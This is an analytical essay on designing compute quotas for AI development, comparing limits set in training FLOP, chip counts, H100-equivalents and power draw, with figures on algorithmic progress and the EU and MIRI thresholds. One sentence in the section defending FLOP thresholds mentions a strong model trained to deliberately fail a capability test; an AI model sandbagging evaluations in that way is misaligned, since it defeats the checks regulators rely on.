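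Improvements in data could continue under a cap, because they don't obviously need growing training runs. AI systems may also soon take over the work of choosing good text, because it consists largely of trying a selection, training a small model and checking its score. Gains may slow, however. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less in large models, which have room for mediocre text, and Forethought cites a paper in which filtering stops helping once there is enough compute. Most of the collections in the experiment were also selected from the same web archive, which can't yield better selections indefinitely.

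Synthetic data could get around that limit, but much of it comes from models more capable than the ones it trains, so it raises the same issue as distillation. It should help developers a great deal as they catch up to existing models, and probably less afterwards. The distinction has made little difference to the published estimates so far. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* left distilled models out of its main analysis, and including them moved the result only from 6 to 5 a year. The paper acknowledges that developers often don't disclose whether a model is distilled, so the main analysis probably included some anyway. Whether the teacher's training compute should count against the student's quota is a matter for the rules on counting FLOP.

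### Which discoveries a cap would have prevented

A cap could also slow progress by depriving researchers of compute for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues 36 innovations in pre-training modern language models, about half of which researchers could have made even under strict caps.

Stopping half of the innovations would not necessarily stop half of the gain. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a few changes account for nearly all of it, so a cap's effect depends on whether it would have stopped those. A cap would probably not have stopped the Transformer, which already had an almost eightfold advantage over the LSTM in runs of 10^15 FLOP, a few seconds' work for one H100. A cap on run size tends to hide methods that bring little or no benefit within the cap, such as the Chinchilla correction. According to Forethought, the old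 and new rules perform about equally at 10^20 FLOP, so researchers limited to that scale might have seen no reason to switch, but they would have lost almost nothing by keeping the old rule.

Proposed caps are much looser than that. The draft treaty's 10^24 FLOP is nearly eighty times the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated their total. Developers could have found both of the big changes within that limit and used them there at nearly full effect. A further change of the same kind, if one exists, might be just as easy to find. Such changes have been rare, so a cap may well erode in jumps, with several years of little change followed by a new design that multiplies effective compute tenfold within one revision period.

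A ceiling therefore needs more than one value of *a*. While developers are still catching up with pre-agreement models, something like Ho's tenfold a year is the most reasonable guess, and Scher's twentyfold is possible. After that the rate should fall. The small-scale experiments suggest 1.6-fold to 2.2-fold a year, but they leave out reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress, and most kinds of synthetic data, so the true figure is probably higher. Threefold a year is still a usable middle value for this later stage, though nobody has measured the rate under those conditions.

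## Quotas set in training FLOP

A quota in training FLOP limits the number of operations used to train a model, whatever chips perform them. If chips double in speed, the run finishes in half the time. If they cost half as much or use half the electricity, the developer saves money. None of these changes affects the number of operations or the resulting model. In the erosion formula, *h* is therefore 1 and only *a* remains.

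Cheaper hardware lets more parties reach the limit. If performance per dollar keeps growing by a factor of 1.49 a year, the price of the example's run will fall from about $340 million to about $100 million in three years, but the lower price won't make the resulting model any better. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler draw this distinction in *Training Compute Thresholds*, where they criticise a clause of the EU AI Act that lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons to amend its threshold, and suspect that it reflects a misunderstanding. Regulators may want to raise a threshold that has begun to catch small firms, but better hardware doesn't make a model at the threshold more dangerous. The danger at a given threshold increases with better algorithms and data, which a FLOP quota doesn't limit.

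### Counting the operations

Developers can count a run's FLOP from the model or from the chips. To process one token (a word or part of a word), a dense model, which uses all its parameters every time, performs about two operations per parameter: a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. That gives

*FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

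Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its count is

*6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP*

A 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which Heim co-wrote and which is also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, compares this figure with a more detailed count that includes the extra computation long texts require. That count is 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% higher. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation uses only the parameters active for each token. The example's 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP would be enough to train a dense model of 1.7 trillion parameters on about 33 trillion tokens.

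Counting FLOP from the chips uses the formula given earlier: chips × speed × utilisation × time. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,384 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would take 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. But utilisation usually ranges from 20% to 60%, so if an inspector knew only the number of chips and the length of the run, their highest estimate would be three times their lowest.

The Joint Research Centre study found that, for 23 models that allow both counts, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. It suggests that developers report both counts, that regulators use the geometric mean, and that a gap of more than tenfold be treated as evidence of a breach.

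Such errors matter little for a threshold that only has to get the order of magnitude right. Under a quota, however, parties will probably go up to the limit and prefer whichever count is lower. At *a* = 3, a factor of 1.4 equals nearly four months of algorithmic progress. The hardware count is harder to manipulate because it includes everything the chips did. It also lets the developer keep the model's design secret, but it can't separate exempt operations from those that count toward the quota. The more exemptions a quota has, the more its inspectors must rely on the developer's description of the training.

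Drafters also have to define an operation. Heim and Koessler recommend that the EU refer only to "operations", since future models may do much of their arithmetic with whole numbers instead of floating-point numbers. The Joint Research Centre study estimates that the 6 in the formula might drop to 0.16 for BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with simple additions. But the study bases that estimate on the energy BitNet saves, not the operations it performs, so gains in hardware efficiency would affect a quota that used it more.

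### Per run or per year

A limit per run suits a capability ceiling, where the concern is the most capable single model, but it doesn't limit the number of runs. The example cluster has time for three and a half runs at the limit every year, and its owner can apply the lessons of each run to the next. Experiments may also escape the limit. The Joint Research Centre study would exclude discarded experiments from a model's count because they don't change the final model's parameters. A party could then use most of its computing for the research that drives *a*.

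It can also be unclear where one run ends and another begins. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into a mixture of experts. The study would count only the largest, so the combined model would count as 10^25 FLOP even though it took 10^26. The study acknowledges that developers could hide FLOP this way.

Changes to finished models raise a similar problem. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties under the EU's rules only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Three companies in succession could nearly double the total without any of them crossing that threshold. A quota would have to count the compute that each successive owner adds to the model.

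A yearly total covers everything a party trains, including experiments and failed runs, and inspectors don't have to decide which model an operation belongs to. This makes it the natural form for an agreement on shares. It is a weak ceiling on the compute used for any single model, because a party allowed 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP a year could train 340 models with 10^24 FLOP each or put everything into one. It could also start a run late in one year and finish it in the next, using both years' allowances to put 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP into one model. Companies might also pool their allowances to train a larger model.

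An agreement could limit training compute both per model, to 10^26 FLOP counted across years and owners, and per party, to 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP a year. A party could then complete three full-sized runs a year and have 4 × 10^25 FLOP left for experiments. Neither the EU's thresholds nor MIRI's include a yearly total.

### The EU's threshold and MIRI's limits

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total (European Commission, 2025). Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass this threshold. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Meta was free to train Llama 3.1 405B, even though its training compute was nearly four times the threshold. A provider can argue that a model above the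 threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can decide that a model below it does.

The Joint Research Centre study recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 because regulators could not examine all the models that 10^25 would soon cover. Its forecasts of how many models that would be, for dates up to August 2026, range from 25 to about 2,000. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a 2023 US executive order had already set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

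The largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to pick out the leading models has to rise about as fast, whereas a ceiling has to fall by a factor of *a* each year. If both started at 10^25 FLOP, a year later the threshold should be 4 or 5 × 10^25 and the ceiling, at *a* = 3, should be 3.3 × 10^24. The EU's experience with its threshold is therefore a poor guide to how a quota should change.

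MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require developers to declare any other run above 10^22 FLOP and obtain approval before starting it. MIRI chose 10^22 so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. People could keep using models that predate the agreement, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, but could add no more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training, which refines a model after pre-training.

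MIRI's staff don't think today's frontier models pose the kind of danger that concerns them. They still set the limits below that frontier, because nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence or a system that could automate AI research, and today's best models may be close. They note that AI companies can no longer rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. They compare the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and say the right decision is to brake.

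MIRI also expects the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, while algorithms continue to improve. If they improve threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would then achieve as much as a run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. At the tenfold rate that Ho considers most likely, it could match a run of up to 10^26 FLOP today, and most of the safety margin would be gone before the treaty took effect. A higher limit would be easier to enforce, since a cluster of 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 1,000, but MIRI gave this little weight.

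To slow the quota's loss of meaning, monitors would probably allow only algorithms that existed before the agreement. If that worked, *a* would stay at 1 for every approved run. But monitors can't check which algorithms a developer uses without looking at how it trains its models, so developers would lose the secrecy that makes a plain FLOP count acceptable to them.

### What the count leaves out

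In an essay written with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argues that FLOP have become a worse proxy for capability since the EU drafted its law. At that time, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of a model's training compute. Developers now also use a lot of compute in other phases, where an operation can add much more capability than in pre-training or may not be counted.

Reasoning training is the clearest example. OpenAI probably made o1 by training GPT-4o further, with less than a tenth of the original compute. On its "high" setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48%. Some of the gain comes from o1 generating longer reasoning before it answers, but Epoch AI estimates that spending the extra training compute on more pre-training instead would have changed almost nothing. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements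 after pre-training can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At a threefold improvement a year, that equals one and a half to nearly three years of progress in pre-training.

Adding post-training to the count is simple, but it only helps a little. If post-training takes a tenth as much compute as pre-training, the total rises by 10%, however much the model improves. A more accurate count would give post-training operations more weight, but nobody knows the right weights, and they probably depend on the model.

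MIRI's separate limit is a crude and strict substitute. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training took about a fifth of its compute, or roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is seven times what MIRI would allow. The Joint Research Centre study is more lenient and would exempt techniques from detailed tracking if together they use less than 20% of a model's training compute, unless the regulator asks about them. That exemption reduces paperwork under a reporting law, but under a quota it could exempt the whole step from GPT-4o to o1.

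The FLOP count for a distilled model depends on how much of the teacher's compute is included. Suppose the example's model of 1.7 trillion parameters teaches a student of 100 billion, and both process the same 10 trillion tokens during distillation. Training the student takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Running the teacher takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and training the teacher took 3.4 × 10^26.

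| What counts towards the student | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 6 × 10^24 |
| The same, plus running the teacher | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| The same, plus training the teacher | 3.8 × 10^26 |

The student stays below the EU's threshold on the narrowest count but exceeds the example's quota on the broadest. The Joint Research Centre study would include only the compute used to run the teacher. The Commission's guidelines also include the original model's training, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If MIRI's treaty adopted the Commission's rule, it would forbid anyone to distil a model that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. This would close the gap in principle, as long as inspectors know that there was a teacher.

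Training records often won't show the compute used to generate synthetic data, because a developer can train on text that another model wrote without recording where it came from. Even an honest developer may not know how much compute the text took. One public collection, UltraFeedback, contains the output of 17 models, many with undisclosed training compute. A developer may also generate a hundred answers to keep one. For such reasons, the Joint Research Centre study would exclude synthetic data that other developers could reuse. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the EU includes the compute spent on generating it.

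Generating training data can take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter of the pre-training budget. The Go program AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to produce each move and only 10^11 to learn from it, so a count that ignored data generation would have missed more than 99% of the compute. The study would include AlphaGo Zero's moves because they depended on the program's own state during training. A broad rule can therefore work when a developer generates the data on chips that inspectors already watch, but it can't cover text from the open web or from a model in a country outside the agreement.

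A limit on training does not cover what users gain by running a finished model for longer or giving it tools such as a web browser. Epoch AI shows that OpenAI's o3 does significantly better with tools than without, after the same training. A yearly quota could also count use. At two operations per parameter and token, 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP would then let the party either train the example's model or have it process 100 trillion tokens, but not both. Such a quota would limit everything the chips do, and counting the chips would probably be simpler. Alternatively, inspectors could monitor use directly. Barnett suggests that this might be manageable if dangerous amounts of running time require large clusters, which his proposed regime would monitor anyway.

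### The defence of FLOP as a filter

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter. They argue that even "a very crude proxy for risk" can justify a light requirement, such as reporting a model and testing it, while the test results determine any more burdensome restrictions. Training FLOP are also known in advance, open to outside checks, and hard to game. A developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas it could train a strong model to deliberately fail a capability test.

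They also consider, but advise against, writing the law in effective compute, which would seem to remove the erosion problem. Researchers haven't agreed on which performance to measure or at what stage, and nobody can measure that performance reliably until the model exists. A quota therefore can't avoid erosion just by switching to a unit like effective compute.

Epoch AI agrees that FLOP could still help regulators decide which models to examine, since the most capable ones will probably continue to come from the largest compute budgets, but it fears that the count may eventually fail even at this. Heim's own advice has changed in ways that support this concern. In 2024, he and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1%. The Joint Research Centre study he co-wrote a year later counts, by default, all computation that directly contributes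 to the model's parameters, and says its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

This defence doesn't cover a quota, because a ban is not a light duty. Heim and Koessler allow for stricter uses of a threshold when it is so high that it affects only a few rich companies. The example's 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP might be high enough, but MIRI's 10^24 FLOP would not be, because training with that much compute costs only about a million dollars.

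MIRI favors a low limit because it considers permitting a dangerous model, which may be irreversible, much worse than banning a harmless one and losing its benefits. Exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles would reduce that loss. Someone who thinks that superintelligence is far off, or that developers could control it, has much less reason to accept so blunt a rule, even with better counting.

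### The example quota over three years

The table assumes that the parties settle the counting rules and keep the example quota at 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP per run. It shows how much effective compute the quota permits if effective compute per FLOP grows 1.6-fold a year (the low estimate from small-scale experiments), threefold (the middle value for progress at the frontier) or tenfold (the likely rate while developers can still copy better models).

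| Years after the start | *a* = 1.6 | *a* = 3 | *a* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 5.4 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 3.4 × 10^27 |
| 2 | 8.7 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 3.4 × 10^28 |
| 3 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 9.2 × 10^27 | 3.4 × 10^29 |

New chips would not change any of these figures. To hold effective compute at its starting value at the middle rate, the parties would have to lower the quota to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP after two years and keep cutting it. The party would still own its 100,000 H100s, which would need 100 days to reach the limit at first, 11 days after two years of cuts, and less than four days after three. Inspectors would have less time to notice a run that was about to break the quota, and faster chips would shorten that time further.

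## Quotas counted in chips

A limit on chips avoids most of the disputes over which operations to count, but chips vary in how much computing they can do. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B300 of 2025 performs about 20 times as many 16-bit operations per second as its V100 of 2017. A quota that counted the two equally would have let a party's computing speed grow by the same factor in eight years. Drafters can give faster chips more weight, as MIRI does with its H100-equivalents, but then they have to agree on how to measure a chip's speed.

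### The raw count

Under a raw count, *h* is the yearly growth in speed per chip. Epoch AI finds that the 16-bit speed of machine-learning chips has grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that speed per chip grew 1.6-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 1.7, in systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up between 2019 and 2025. After three years, the newest chip is 2.5 times as fast at the lower rate and 4.1 times as fast at the higher one.

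A reasonable middle value for *h* is 1.36, with 1.6 as the high case. The general figure is lower because it includes cheap and mid-range chips, while the builders of leading supercomputers mostly buy the best. A party with a fixed number of chips would do the same, which seems to favor 1.6 for a quota. But the period that Pilz and colleagues studied spans the move from the V100 to the H100, an eightfold gain in 16-bit speed, and growth has been slower since. The H100 of September 2022 reaches 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, the B200 of March 2024 2.2 × 10^15, and the B300 of August 2025 2.5 × 10^15. That is a factor of 2.5 in just under three years, or about 1.38 a year. Most of that gain came with the B200, and the B300 added only 14%, so either rate will be wrong over any single year.

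A raw count also needs a definition of a chip. Pilz and colleagues count a processor as an AI chip if it supports the number formats common in AI training, has circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices and has fast memory, or if somebody has used it to train a notable model. A treaty could borrow this definition, but manufacturers could still join two processors in one package and sell the result as one chip.

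Raw chip counts also work badly for an agreement on shares. If one state may buy B300s and another has to rely on Huawei's Ascend 920, equal numbers of chips give the first 2.8 times the 16-bit speed of the second. If the second state has Nvidia's H20 instead, the ratio is about 17.

### Replacing the fleet

A new chip changes nothing until a party installs it. Suppose a party starts with 100,000 of the newest chips and each year replaces the oldest fifth with the newest then on sale. Measured against its speed at the start, the fleet's speed after *t* years, up to the fifth, is

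*(1 − t/5) + (h + h² + … + h^t) / 5*

The first term is what remains of the original fleet, and the second adds up the replacements. After three years at *h* = 1.36, for example, two fifths of the chips are original, and one fifth each run at 1.36, 1.85 and 2.52 times the original speed. The whole fleet is then 1.55 times as fast as it was at the start.

| Years after the start | Newest chip, *h* = 1.36 | Fleet, *h* = 1.36 | Newest chip, *h* = 1.6 | Fleet, *h* = 1.6 |
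|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.07 | 1.60 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.85 | 1.24 | 2.56 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 2.52 | 1.55 | 4.10 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 3.42 | 2.03 | 6.55 | 3.16 |
| 5 | 4.65 | 2.76 | 10.5 | 5.06 |

At the lower rate, the fleet speeds up by 7% in the first year. In the fifth year it speeds up by 36%, the same rate as the newest chips, and from then on its speed stays about 1.7 years behind theirs. Parties that judged a raw count by its first two years would think it much more stable than it is.

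Adding algorithmic progress at *a* = 3 makes the delay look smaller. After three years, a FLOP quota permits 27 times the original effective compute. A raw chip count permits 42 times if the party replaces a fifth of its chips each year, and 68 times if it replaces all of them as soon as a faster chip appears.

The table assumes that the party starts with the best chips on the market, but the 100,000 H100s in the example are no longer the best. Their owner could replace a fifth of them with B300s at once and gain 30% in total speed, or replace them all and have 2.5 times the speed. With all of them replaced, the same 100-day run at 40% utilisation would yield 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 3.4 × 10^26. Anyone setting a quota as a raw chip count should therefore base it on the speed of the newest chips the party can buy, whatever chips it owns.

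The dominant chip has changed every two or three years, though this history is little guide to how fast parties would replace chips under a quota. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the V100 made up more than 90% of installed performance between 2019 and 2021, the A100 had become the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 passed half of the total by July 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, the world had 1.9 million Nvidia GB200 chips and 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025, which together provided roughly 40% of all AI computing speed.

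But owners mostly added those chips to the ones they had. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the year-end stock would have been new even if nobody had scrapped any chips. Under a fixed count, a party can install a new chip only by giving up an old one. Each place in the quota is therefore valuable, and a rich party would probably replace more than a fifth of its chips each year. An agreement could limit replacements as well as the total, and inspectors could check deliveries against both limits.

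### Counting by speed

The alternative is to count how much computing the chips can do. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 65% more chips than in the quarter before, but their combined performance doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because more of them were of a faster type.

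To convert a chip into H100-equivalents, drafters divide its peak speed by that of an H100 in the same number format. TPP instead multiplies the peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits:

*H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP*

*B300: 2,500 × 16 = 40,000 TPP*

Either way, a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s. The example's owner could exchange the 100,000 H100s for about 39,600 B300s, which would take less space but be no faster in total. The quota has become a cap of 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 1.58 billion TPP, so neither the number of chips nor the rate of replacement matters any more.

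This also makes different manufacturers' chips comparable. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports on a database that converts chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei to H100-equivalents. By the database's count, the world total was above 15 million in January 2026, so the example cluster would have been less than 1% of it. Two states with equal quotas in this unit would have equal peak speeds, even if one needed nearly three times as many chips.

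### Number formats

The conversion depends on the number format. The table below uses Epoch AI's hardware data to convert the same five chips by their speed in 32-bit and in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | H100-equivalents at 32 bits | H100-equivalents at 16 bits | TPP at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 5,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 1 | 15,800 |
| AMD MI300X | 2.4 | 1.3 | 20,800 |
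| Nvidia B200 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 35,200 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 40,000 |

The B200 is slower than the H100 in 32-bit arithmetic, and AMD's chip is two and a half times as fast as the B200. But the B200 is much faster than both in 16-bit arithmetic, because Nvidia has focused its improvements on what AI developers need. A quota set in 32-bit speed would therefore let its holder get 2.4 times as much 16-bit compute just by switching from H100s to B200s.

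Multiplying by the number of bits was meant to remove this dependence, but it does so only when halving the bits exactly doubles the speed, which is often not the case. Modern chips run 16-bit arithmetic in tensor cores, circuits that only multiply matrices. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates from limited data that 16-bit arithmetic on these cores is roughly ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. An H100, for example, has a TPP of about 2,100 at 32 bits and 15,800 at 16 bits. A treaty that uses TPP should take the highest value a chip reaches in any format.

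That rule becomes more important as manufacturers concentrate on 4-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA advertises 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for its new Vera Rubin platform. If that is the speed of a single chip, as it appears to be, the chip has a TPP of 200,000 and counts as 12.6 H100s. Someone who compared operations per second without adjusting for bit length would count it as 50 H100s. If the treaty measured only 16-bit speed, making a chip's 4-bit arithmetic faster would not raise its count at all.

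Even a well-designed TPP limit lets a party gain by using fewer bits. TPP counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one, but if a model learns almost as well from 8-bit operations, its developer gets nearly twice the useful training from the same quota. Pilz and colleagues note that between 2019 and 2025 developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training and partly on to 8-bit. Going from 16 bits to 4 could bring another factor of four, if training remains accurate enough. At *a* = 3, that equals about 15 months of algorithmic progress. Unlike the gains from faster chips, this gain is limited, because a number can't shrink much below 4 bits and still be useful.

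A drafter also has to exclude the higher speeds that manufacturers often advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip may skip some zeros. Pilz and colleagues use only non-sparse speeds, and a quota should too, or parties will argue over which speed on the data sheet applies.

### What peak speed leaves out

The share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, called utilisation, depends partly on software, which a party can improve without changing its hardware. MLPerf is an industry benchmark that measures how quickly systems complete set training tasks. According to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, software changes in the newest round made AMD's systems about 20% faster on the same hardware and Nvidia's 20 to 85% faster, depending on the task. A party that starts at 40% utilisation would reach 48% with a 20% gain and 74% with an 85% gain. Companies tune heavily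 for MLPerf, so an ordinary training run will probably gain less. A speed limit also doesn't restrict how long runs last, although longer runs, like better utilisation, can add only a limited amount of compute.

Memory matters more when people use a model than when developers train it. To generate the next token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and do about two operations with each. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the time for the simplest case, a small model on one chip, as the longer of two times:

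*reading time = size of the model in bytes ÷ memory speed*

*arithmetic time = 2 × parameters × number of requests ÷ peak FLOP/s*

A chip roughly like an H100 performs 10^15 operations and reads 3 × 10^12 bytes a second. If it runs a model of 8 billion parameters stored in 2 bytes each, reading the model takes 5.3 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one request takes 0.016 milliseconds, so the chip spends almost all its time waiting for memory. It can use one reading for many requests at once, but the arithmetic takes as long as the reading only when there are about 333 requests. With fewer requests, a chip with twice the peak speed and the same memory would generate text no faster.

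Splitting a model over several chips lets each chip read a smaller part, but the chips then have to exchange results at every layer of the model. Erdil shows that this delay grows with the number of chips, so beyond some point adding more makes each answer slower, whatever the budget. With faster links, more chips can be added before this happens. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, has measured how well chips run Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on recorded sessions of AI agents writing software. Its *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* reports that when each user receives 72 tokens a second, a B200 generates 4,015 tokens a second in total and a GB300, in a rack of 72 closely linked chips, generates 19,064. The GB300 generates 4.7 times as many tokens, although its peak 16-bit speed is only 14% higher. The GB300 differs in other ways too, but the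 links probably explain much of the gap.

For a long time, peak speed overstated how much new chips had improved. Epoch AI found in 2023 that computing speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and memory speed doubled only about every four years. Recently, peak speed has understated the improvement. Li (2026) introduced an Inference Performance Index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index measures how well chips perform inference, which means running a finished model, and it accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as computing speed. Nine days later, Li combined the index with chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit computing speed had grown 2.6-fold.

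*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT, describes an index that estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when an agent has already stored 262,000 tokens of earlier work and adds about 1,000 new ones per request. Memory is unusually important because the chip has to read each agent's stored tokens separately. By this measure, one GB300 is worth eight H200s, though its 16-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. Total capacity grew 4.6-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 because chip sales are uncertain. By the end of that period, Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, supplied about 73% of the capacity for agents but only half of the peak speed.

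If a quota had fixed a party's 8-bit speed and the party had changed its mix of chips as the rest of the world did, the number of agents it could run would still have grown about 1.8-fold in that year (4.6 / 2.6). A limit in H100-equivalents thus has an *h* of 1 for arithmetic and, at least in that year, about 1.8 for running agents. The second value is higher than the 1.36 for a raw count when parties always buy the newest chip, but the 1.36 measures only 16-bit speed. A raw count would also have allowed far more growth in the number of agents than a limit in H100-equivalents.

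There are good reasons not to project the 1.8 forward. The index estimates what hardware could do with good software, and in a test on Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half of the estimate. The switch to Blackwell was also an unusually large step. Epoch AI expects the next one, to the Vera Rubin VR200, to multiply capacity per chip by only about 2.2. Some of that gain will come from higher peak speed, which a quota in H100-equivalents would count.

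A treaty could use the index itself as its unit, which would suit an agreement to limit how many AI agents a state can run. But the result depends on the assumed task. A shorter stored history, for example, would make memory count for less and arithmetic for more. States would have reason to favor whichever task made their own chips look slow, and the task would need updating as people used models differently. It would be simpler to cap total memory speed alongside FLOP/s, which would stop a party from increasing both.

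Peak speed is still the better measure for a ceiling on training, though reinforcement learning complicates this. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from many long attempts at a task, and generating those attempts is inference. As developers spend more of their compute on this kind of training, more of the gains in the index become gains in training too.

### The limit of sixteen H100s

MIRI's draft treaty lets a developer keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Its figure of 730 days for such a cluster to reach 10^24 FLOP follows from

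*10^24 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 730 days*

That speed is the H100's full 16-bit peak, or half its 8-bit peak. The estimate of 730 days is therefore fair for a skilled developer training in 8 bits, but far too short for one training in 16 bits.

The treaty sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. If the limit were 16 chips, a developer could use 16 of whichever chip was newest.

| Sixteen chips of this type | Days to 10^24 FLOP at full 16-bit peak | Years at 40% of 16-bit peak |
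|---|---|---|
| H100 | 730 | 5.0 |
| B200 | 329 | 2.3 |
| B300 | 289 | 2.0 |

With B300s, the run takes less than ten months on MIRI's assumption, and a ten-month project is much easier to keep secret than a two-year one. Sixteen Vera Rubin chips would need only 36 days if they deliver their advertised speed and developers learn to train in 4-bit numbers at 40% of it. Training at that speed may not be possible, since the advertised speed may apply only to running models rather than training them.

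Better algorithms shorten the time further. Sixteen B300s need 289 days to finish a run of 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.36-fold, sixteen of the next year's chips could train an equally capable model in 71 days, and sixteen of the following year's in 17. Under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, the time would fall from 730 days to 243 after one year and 81 after two. Counting in H100-equivalents instead of chips therefore gives the parties roughly one more year before a hidden cluster becomes as dangerous.

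MIRI's chosen wording would allow a developer six B300s, which count as 15.2 H100s, but not seven. Those six would train models no faster than the H100s they replace. For running models, the index would rate them as equal to 48 H200s if they performed as well as they do in a full rack, though such a small group might not. Only 16 H200s would be legal, because the H200 has the same peak speed as the H100.

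MIRI concedes that monitors probably couldn't reliably find clusters as small as 16 H100s, and it worries more about large hidden ones. Even a legal cluster could pass 10^22 FLOP unsupervised, though the treaty requires approval above that level. At the speed MIRI assumes, 16 H100s would take a little more than a week to pass it, and 16 B300s would take three days.

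## Quotas set by power draw

A power quota limits the electricity that a party's AI data centres may draw, and lets the party choose its chips. This avoids converting chips into H100-equivalents, but each new generation of chips does more computing per watt. In the erosion formula, *h* is therefore the yearly growth in computing speed per watt. Drafters also have to say which equipment the limit covers, because the chips use less than half of a data centre's power.

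### Where to put the meter

A quota could cap the rated power of the AI chips alone, meaning the most each chip should draw at full load. It could instead cap the power of the servers, which also contain ordinary processors, storage and internal links. A cap on IT power would cover all computing equipment, including the switches that connect the servers, and a cap on facility power would add cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI estimates that in a data centre full of Nvidia GB200s at peak operation, servers draw 1.53 times as much power as their AI chips, IT power is 1.14 times server power, and facility power is 1.4 times IT power. Facility power is therefore about 2.44 times chip power, close to the factor of 2.5 used for the example's 175 MW.

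| What the quota caps | Multiple of rated chip power | Share of facility power | 100,000 H100s at these ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1 | 41% | 70 MW |
| Servers | 1.53 | 63% | 107 MW |
| All computing equipment (IT power) | 1.74 | 71% | 122 MW |
| Whole facility | 2.44 | 100% | 171 MW |

A treaty quota of 100 MW with no further definition would allow about 143,000 H100s if it covered chip power, and 59,000 if it covered facility power.

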